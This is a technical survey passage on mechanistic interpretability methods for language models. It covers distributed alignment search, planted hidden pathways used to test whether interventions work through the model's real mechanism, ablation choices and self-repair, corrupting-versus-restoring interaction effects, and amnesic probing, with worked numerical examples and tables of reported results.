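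Wu and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the evidence from real models. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a log-odds measure can show a large effect when the probabilities have barely changed. For example, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. This objection is weaker here because GPT-2's typical odds in favour of the correct name were about 33:1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would lower them to about 6:1. Several components with this effect could together change the answer.

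Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so each direction may only produce one fixed answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about where GPT-2 stores the position signal. They disagree mainly about what to call a direction elsewhere that can have the same effect. Whatever it is called, patching this direction changes the answer, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction to find the answer.

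### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates activations before swapping part of them. No rotation will isolate a quantity that the network stores nonlinearly, so a researcher might allow a more flexible transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can make the test meaningless. If the transformation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves that task, some transformation matches the two.

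The main assumptions are that each layer's activation identifies the input uniquely, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The transformation can then, in effect, recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation that produces that answer. Because the transformation can compute the answer itself, a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

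The problem also occurs in experiments. The researchers used a flexible transformation, itself a small neural network, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to identify the name that had not been repeated. The transformation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations did much worse on untrained models, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

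That pattern favours rotations, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can perform part of the computation themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to store such a causal variable nonlinearly. If that is still true, restricting the search to linear transformations has done little harm so far.

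Testing on new data can expose some of the overfitting. When the training and test prompts used different names, the flexible transformation's accuracy was low. But this check wouldn't have caught the MLP direction in GPT-2, which kept its effect on new names.

Linear transformations can have this problem too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary English model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. Suppose its value is −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and the value along another direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from the second sentence into the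 first gives (0, 1), which makes the verb plural even though both subjects are singular.

The experiment would suggest that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". This resembles what happens in Makelov's network, but here the direction that changes the output isn't dormant. The model routinely uses it to make verbs agree, and the patch gives it a normal value. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS finds such false features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition when it uses linear transformations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

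*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs by whether swaps between them work, instead of reporting one overall accuracy. This can show where a hypothesis fails, but a swap that gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism still counts as working.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the model's own mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

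Each planted unit responds to one direction u in the input x of a later MLP layer:

activity = ReLU(u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention raises u·x above b, the unit activates and pushes the model towards one of the answers. Exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation typically changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 20.

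Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and connected them in four ways. The first design uses new units, the second drives one existing neuron, and the third spreads the push over 64 existing neurons. All three make at least one neuron active outside its usual range, so these pathways can be detected by examining single units. The fourth design spreads the push over 128 neurons and clips each to its usual range, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

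They then patched the residual stream at an earlier layer, using whole activations, differences of means at various strengths and several versions of DAS. After each intervention, they switched off the planted pathways. If an intervention had produced the predicted answer but stopped doing so with the pathways off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

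### A test that looks at later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), doesn't require knowing where the pathways are. It uses ordinary prompts to record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. After an intervention, the test runs the model again and forces every later neuron to stay within its range for the answer the intervention produced. The score is the share of a typical margin that this removes:

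HPC = (margin before limiting − margin after limiting) / typical margin on ordinary prompts

Negative scores count as zero. Suppose a patch makes the model prefer "are" by 5 units of log-odds, limiting the neurons reduces this to 1, and the typical margin is 4. HPC is then (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so abnormal neuron activity contributed as much to the preference as the typical margin on an ordinary prompt. A change that has no effect on later layers scores zero, and Grant and colleagues would call such a change harmless for most claims.

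Liu and Chen compared HPC with distance measures on successful interventions only. They calculated how often each measure scored a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table's visible-pathway columns average the three designs. The last column shows results for a version of HPC that first moves the later activations towards combinations found in similar ordinary runs.

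| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with correction, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
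| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour distance is often worse than guessing, and local principal component distance gives nearly the same results. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism takes a larger push. If so, the low scores partly reflect how sensitive the planted units are, and a researcher shouldn't conclude that nearby activations are especially suspicious.

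Distance worked better when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying interventions in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin. So distance contains some information about disturbance in general, but much of it disappears when only successes are compared, which are the results a researcher would publish.

Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, and so was the practical check proposed by Grant and colleagues, which adds the abnormal part of an activation to other ordinary activations. The check's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, with the highest on a small artificial network, where it also rarely flagged harmless changes.

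The high HPC scores for visible pathways are close to a best case, because Liu and Chen designed those pathways to cause the kind of abnormality that HPC measures. For the pathways made of new units, limiting neurons to their usual range switches off the planted units, which is almost how the researchers defined a wrong-mechanism success. The scores are also less stable than they appear from the averages. When the researchers reran one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the HPC score from 0.86 to 0.76.

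In-range pathways are the harder case, and HPC did badly on most of them. The correction raised the scores considerably for both Pythia models and for Qwen on the agreement task, but not for GPT-2 or Qwen on the gender task. No test Liu and Chen tried was reliably better than guessing on in-range pathways in Qwen's gender task.

### Optimised interventions find the shortcuts

DAS searches for whatever direction makes swaps produce the predicted answer, so it can find a planted pathway if that pathway makes the task easier. The table shows the percentage of DAS successes in which a visible planted pathway supplied more than half the margin. Each range covers the three designs. For the last column, Liu and Chen excluded the 32 main directions of variation and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model from the search.

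| Model | Gender | Agreement | Gender, restricted DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95 | 0–7 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 76–89 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 92–98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 100 |

Liu and Chen attribute the low figures for agreement in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal, which leaves little to gain from a shortcut. DAS also used in-range pathways much less, in 6–25% of its successes on gender. These percentages describe what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists and don't measure how often training creates one.

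Restricted DAS should rarely succeed if the excluded directions contain the real signal. On the gender task, it still succeeded in 8–26% of cases, nearly always through planted pathways in GPT-2 and Qwen. A researcher who trusted those successes would have wrongly concluded that the signal was in a part of the activation that doesn't carry it.

Adding a penalty to DAS training helped in GPT-2. The penalty rises when activations in later MLP layers leave the region typical of the desired answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, it cut the share of successes that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, and at least 92% of its remaining gender successes still relied on the planted pathways, because it had no access to the real signal and little else to use.

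### What unmodified models show

Liu and Chen also ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways, and added the task with repeated names for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. For whole-activation patches, differences of means and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task, and in most cases none were. This is reassuring for standard interventions, at least for pathways visible in single units.

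When the researchers excluded only one main direction and the direction DAS had already found, restricted DAS succeeded in 24–33% of cases in Pythia-6.9B, yet none of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. This is probably because the real signal is spread over many directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that a success in an unexpected subspace needn't be an illusion.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender were suspicious. All came from last-token patches that pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody knows the true mechanism here and later layers may compensate when HPC limits their neurons. But a researcher would want to examine them before using them as evidence.

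To check how informative the reassuring results were, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The threshold detected 80–94% of the successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. For gender in Pythia-6.9B, it detected 94% and 0.3%, respectively.

If we treat the 2,232 clean successes as independent and use those two detection rates, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than about 0.15% of them rely on visible pathways. But the same result is compatible with almost half of them relying on in-range pathways. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only every second layer after the patch, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions.

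HPC would probably also miss the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Patching along it adds a position signal in a direction that later heads normally use, so the neurons after it may all behave normally. The gender direction in *Parasite Features* poses the same problem, because it sets the verb direction to an ordinary plural value. In both cases, copying the whole activation is a better check. In GPT-2 it didn't reduce the preference for the correct name, and in the imagined English model it would leave the verb singular.

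## What does ablating one component measure besides that component's own role?

Replacing a whole component avoids the misleading directions that a search for a subspace can find, but some of the measured effect still comes from the replacement value and some from how the rest of the network responds to the change.

### What the replacement value removes and adds

Suppose a component's value is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the model's output equals that value. Define damage as the average squared error in the output. Replacing the value with zero gives errors of 9 and 11, so the damage is (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Replacing it with the mean, 10, gives a damage of 1. Replacing it with the value from a randomly chosen input gives a damage of 2, because that value is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about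 the input. Zero ablation removes that difference, but 100 of the 101 units of damage come from removing the constant 10.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can also mislead. Suppose the output is 3 or −3 equally often, and later layers use only its absolute value. Replacing it with the output from any other input doesn't affect those layers, but replacing it with the mean, 0, always gives them the wrong absolute value, one that never occurs naturally.

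Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of what the component encoded about the current input, and spoofing is the harm from false information in the replacement value. This false information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the other components and create a divergent representation.

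To limit spoofing, researchers often take the replacement from a closely matched prompt. In the repeated-name task, where GPT-2 has to pick the name that occurs only once, the matched prompt is the same sentence with other names. Building such pairs takes judgement, and some behaviours have no good match. The replacement can still contain useful information about the original prompt, such as its sentence structure.

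### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with the component set to a, full model)]

No replacement that is independent of the input can do better than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. In practice, gradient descent finds the best constant, usually starting from the mean. *MIB* ends the search early if the loss on held-out prompts stops falling.

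Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small on the repeated-name task. The middle column shows the damage from optimal ablation relative to the damage from each method, for the median component.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 18% | 0.828 |
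| Mean | 33% | 0.825 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation is unnecessary. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing, but that depends partly on how a component's role is defined. In the example with 9 and 11, the component supplies the constant 10. A researcher who counts that as part of its role would say optimal ablation understates the component's importance.

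### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

The replacement value matters even more when researchers ablate many components at once to test a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly performs a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. For the repeated-name task, the usual score is

faithfulness = 100% × circuit's log-odds for the correct name / full model's log-odds

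*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) was an early comparison of methods. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting activations with noise to replacing them with values from other prompts, and warned that zeros and noise can both push a model far outside its normal range.

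Noise can also spread the measured effect across more layers. The ROME paper located facts by adding noise to the subject of a sentence and then restoring one part of the network at a time. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noise. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The higher maximum is weaker evidence than the lower average, because the researchers trained each constant to make restoration work as well as possible.

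Miller and colleagues tested the best-known circuit for the repeated-name task, whose discoverers had reported a score of 87%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. Ablating with values from other prompts instead of means lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit left out. The version they consider closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

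The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's log-odds are 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 3.7/4.1, or 90%. Averaging the two ratios, 80% and 500%, gives 290%. On some prompts Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which they took as a sign that the circuit doesn't explain individual cases. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes mostly reflect the definition of the score, because they occur where the full model's effect is small. That explanation is convincing for the outliers but less convincing for the ordinary spread, since scores for even the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 points.

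Some disagreements between ablation methods arise because the methods test different things, rather than from error. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods based on swapping, using the zero-ablation result as the correct answer. None of the methods fully recovered that answer, but all three perfectly recovered the one implied by swapping. A circuit is therefore correct only relative to a task, and the replacement value helps define that task. In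 the task with repeated names, zero ablation tests both how the model knows to output a name and how it chooses between names, while mean ablation tests only how it chooses.

Later work found that circuits change even with a fixed ablation method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small and found that these effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. The circuits changed when the researchers resampled or paraphrased the prompts, or altered the settings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced the effect of paraphrasing to the sentence templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, so a circuit averaged over many templates may describe none of them.

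The score of a single fixed circuit is also noisy. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), drawing a new set of 200 test prompts changed the score by a median of 5.6 points. Smaller differences between two circuits' scores mean little without a larger test set.

### Self-repair

Ablation can understate a component's importance because later components make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers during factual recall and found that another attention layer compensated. The models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the compensation can't come from training with parts missing.

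Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside any influence on later layers. The measure is

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the score rose after the ablation.

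Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from normalisation, a step in which the model divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the activation, so everything left in it counts for more. With S for the divisor before ablation and S′ for the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

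If the original score is 10 and a head adds 0.5 to it, ablating the head when S/S′ is 1.02 changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. If S/S′ is 1.06, the score rises by 0.07, even though the head had been adding to it. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, S/S′ exceeded 1 in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, 99% when it was replaced with the mean and 100% when it was replaced with zeros.

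In the repeated-name task, three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowered the log-odds of the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their normal outputs, the log-odds fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had partly offset the ablation.

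A second group of heads lowers the score of whichever name the model is about to output. Ablating the name movers weakens the model's prediction of that name, so these heads lower its score by less, which partly offsets the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the total repair exactly into three parts. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name triggered 0.97 units of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of these units, the net response of all other components 0.51, and normalisation 0.14.

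Repair was weaker in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 units of direct contribution from Pythia-410M, the log-odds ended up about 0.05 above normal, whereas in Pythia-12B they fell by about 0.38. This is partly because suppression was much stronger to begin with in the small model, at about 25% of the normal log-odds compared with 5% in the large one, so there was more of it to release. The large model still had working backups, since holding them at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 in a separate test, but changes in other components seem to have cancelled some of their help. Gupta and colleagues tested only this one task. If the pattern holds for others, single ablations are most likely to miss important heads in small models, where researchers most often run them.

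### A repair or a fixed response?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that anything in the model reacts to damage. They argue that some components always oppose others, in proportion to the signal they receive, and that ablation reveals this opposition by removing the signal.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the verdict. For any value v that a researcher might put in such a neuron, Ahmad and colleagues define a dose:

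λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Each statement has a partner that differs from it only in truth value. Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it.

Suppose the neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Mean ablation sets it to 3, which gives a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 3/(−2) = −3 for the true statement, which is far past a full reversal. For the false statement it gives +3, which triples the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Averaging over the two statements would therefore mix opposite interventions.

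Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict. If a component switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, but a sloping straight line fitted the contributions of 68 of the directions. For 52 of those 68, the contribution grew as the signal shrank. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

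In GPT-2 small's repeated-name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded along a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. The evidence covers only these two tasks and doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so the line wouldn't predict the effect of zero ablation in the example above. The line does fit Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more of the name movers increased the backups' response step by step. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, "repair" is a misleading name, but single ablations are no easier to interpret, because the measured effect still depends on what other components are doing.

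### Corrupting a component and restoring it

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence directly. They patch each component in both directions between a clean and a corrupted prompt. Corrupting puts the component's corrupted value into the clean run, and restoring puts its clean value into the corrupted run. Write Y(component, rest) for the output, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The two effects are

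corrupting = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

restoring = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

So the effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction, always and exactly.

Two small networks illustrate the interaction. In each, components A and B equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the experiment patches A.

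| Output | Effect of corrupting A | Effect of restoring A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| A·B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |

In the first network, either component is enough on its own, so corrupting A has no effect while B is intact. In the second, both are necessary, so restoring A alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of these two experiments on both networks would conclude that A is irrelevant in one of them.

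Heads in GPT-2 small follow both patterns. The table gives effects on the log-odds in the repeated-name task, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt contains three new names and no repetition.

| Head | Corrupting | Restoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| A backup name mover | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| An induction head, which helps detect the repetition | 1.08 | 0.02 | +1.06 |
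| A previous-token head, which supports induction heads | 0.45 | 0.00 | +0.45 |

The name mover has the largest restoring effect of all 144 heads, but ranks only twelfth when the researchers corrupt heads instead. These effects are averages across prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the restoring effect's standard deviation was larger than its average.

### When the two estimates agree

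The interaction is zero if the later layers just add their inputs. Otherwise, its size depends on how much changing the prompt changes both the component and the rest of the network. For example, when the output is A·B, the interaction is the change in A times the change in B. If both go from 1 to 1.1, restoring A adds 0.1 and the interaction is 0.01. If both go from 1 to 3, restoring A adds 2 and the interaction is 4.

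Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by each estimate and found that, in GPT-2 small, the rankings agreed most when the two prompts were nearly the same.

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Verb agreement, one noun switched between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Repeated names, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year, first year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
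| Repeated names, all names replaced | 0.509 |

In larger models the agreement could be much worse, falling to 0.15 for replaced names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL. The year prompts differ by only two digits, so similar wording doesn't guarantee a small interaction.

Very similar prompts make the estimates agree, but they can also hide part of the mechanism. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing in both runs. With this corruption, all four induction heads in the known circuit drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when all the names change. High agreement can therefore mean that the experiment left out the components whose roles depend most on others.

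Interactions are even less of a problem in compiled transformers, which researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable along its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so an interaction can arise only where one operation reads two values that both changed. Success on these programs is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in trained models.

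### Ablating several components together

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then ablate the top-scoring ones as a group. For two components, the group's effect is

effect of ablating A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

With max(A, B), both single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. With A·B, both single effects and the joint effect are 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. These signs are the reverse of those for the single-component interaction.

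Testing every pair isn't enough either. If the output is max(A, B, C), ablating any one or two of the components changes nothing, but ablating all three changes the output. In general, the effect of ablating a group includes a term for every subset of two or more members. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms.

The missing terms can be larger than the effects researchers report. Ablating the 26 heads of the repeated-name circuit lowered GPT-2 small's log-odds by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered them by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered them by only 3.68, about 2.5 less than the sum. The other heads help the model find the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated, so measuring their effect in only one of these conditions doesn't fully describe what they contribute.

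To avoid testing every subset, Gong and colleagues choose a group of components, measure every other head's effect before and after ablating that group, and rank the heads by how much their effects grow. The change in a head's effect contains all the interactions that link it to the group, so the method needs only two ablation runs per head. After they removed the three name movers, the ranking placed a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. The figure was only 40% after they removed other sets of three heads and caused similar damage, so disturbance in general doesn't make the backups stand out.

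The list of known backups is less certain than this test implies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight had almost the same effect on the answer whether or not the name movers were working, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. They ablated heads using values from other prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues used zeros, so the choice of replacement may even affect which heads count as backups.

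### Why dropping the interaction doesn't help

Subtracting the interaction leaves only the restoring effect, which isolates what flows through the component itself but can miss components that depend on others. In the known circuit, ranking heads by the restoring effect moves the four backups that behave most like name movers from between 15th and 128th place to between 4th and 12th. But of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, all rank in the top 26 by the corrupting effect and only one does by the restoring effect. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt without a repeated name has no effect, because the other parts of the mechanism have no repetition to work on.

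In the A·B network, both components are necessary, and restoring only one gives zero. Their interaction is part of how the model does the task, so removing it from the score removes real dependence between them along with the distortion.

Measuring both effects takes one extra run per component, since all components share the same clean and corrupted runs. A large negative interaction suggests that something else can perform the component's function, and a large positive interaction suggests that the component depends on others. Mean ablation and optimal ablation don't allow this comparison, because the value they insert need not come from any prompt, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the component.

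## How can an effect be attributed to the named concept?

Suppose a researcher builds a difference-of-means vector from honest and dishonest answers, calls it "honesty", and steers a model with it. The model stops agreeing with users' false statements, and the researcher concludes that honesty made the difference. But the researcher chose the name, and at least three other explanations fit the result:

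- General disturbance: any equally strong push might have broken the model's habit of agreeing.
- A correlated concept: the honest answers may also have been blunter, so that bluntness did the work.
- An artefact of construction: if most of the honest answers began with "No", the vector may simply make the model say "No".

An effect has attribution specificity if it comes from the concept the vector is named after. This is separate from whether other behaviours stay the same, because a vector could leave them all intact and still be named after the wrong concept.

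### Removing a property or removing random directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced an early control for general disturbance in *Amnesic Probing*. They asked whether BERT, an older language model, uses grammatical information, such as parts of speech, to predict words. A probe can show that an activation contains this information, but not that the model uses it, so they removed the information and measured how much worse the predictions became.

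The removal method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and trains another on what is left. It repeats this until no classifier does noticeably better than always predicting the most common label. This can remove hundreds of directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, so some damage is likely whatever those directions represent. The researchers therefore compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions.

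Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so general disturbance explains little of the loss. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt word prediction.

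Comparing INLP with the removal of random directions can't rule out that a correlated concept caused the effect, because INLP might also remove something that merely accompanies the property. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the removal. They acknowledge that the removal may still have taken other information, since this result shows only that the labels can make up for the loss. With dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had clearly taken more than the labels.

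Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE removes equally few directions and guarantees that no linear information about the property remains. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after removal, in percent. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

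| What the researchers removed | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| The property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

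With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. But this control was nearly impossible to pass. INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels, and removing 779 random directions almost certainly sets all 768 dimensions of the activation to zero, which is about as much damage as removal can do.

The newer methods passed the control in all three cases, but they also changed the apparent importance of each property. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although a linear probe performed at roughly chance level after all three. Most of INLP's damage was therefore unrelated to the labels, and even a method that passes the control may overstate a property's importance.

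### Did the intervention change the property and nothing else?

Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a more powerful intervention may change the target property more completely but may also damage other information, which makes a change in behaviour harder to attribute to that property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both sides of this trade-off as completeness (how fully the intervention changes the target property) and selectivity (how far it preserves other properties). Selectivity is a form of specificity, measured inside the model instead of in its behaviour.

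They again used BERT, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They aimed to change whether the model represented the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, while preserving the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "keys". They trained separate probes to read the two properties from the changed activation. In the training sentences, the two nouns' numbers were independent, so neither probe could use one noun as a clue to the other.

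An intervention can either set the property to a new value or remove it. If it sets the subject to plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. Removal should leave the probe at 0.5 for each value, and the score is

completeness of removal = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

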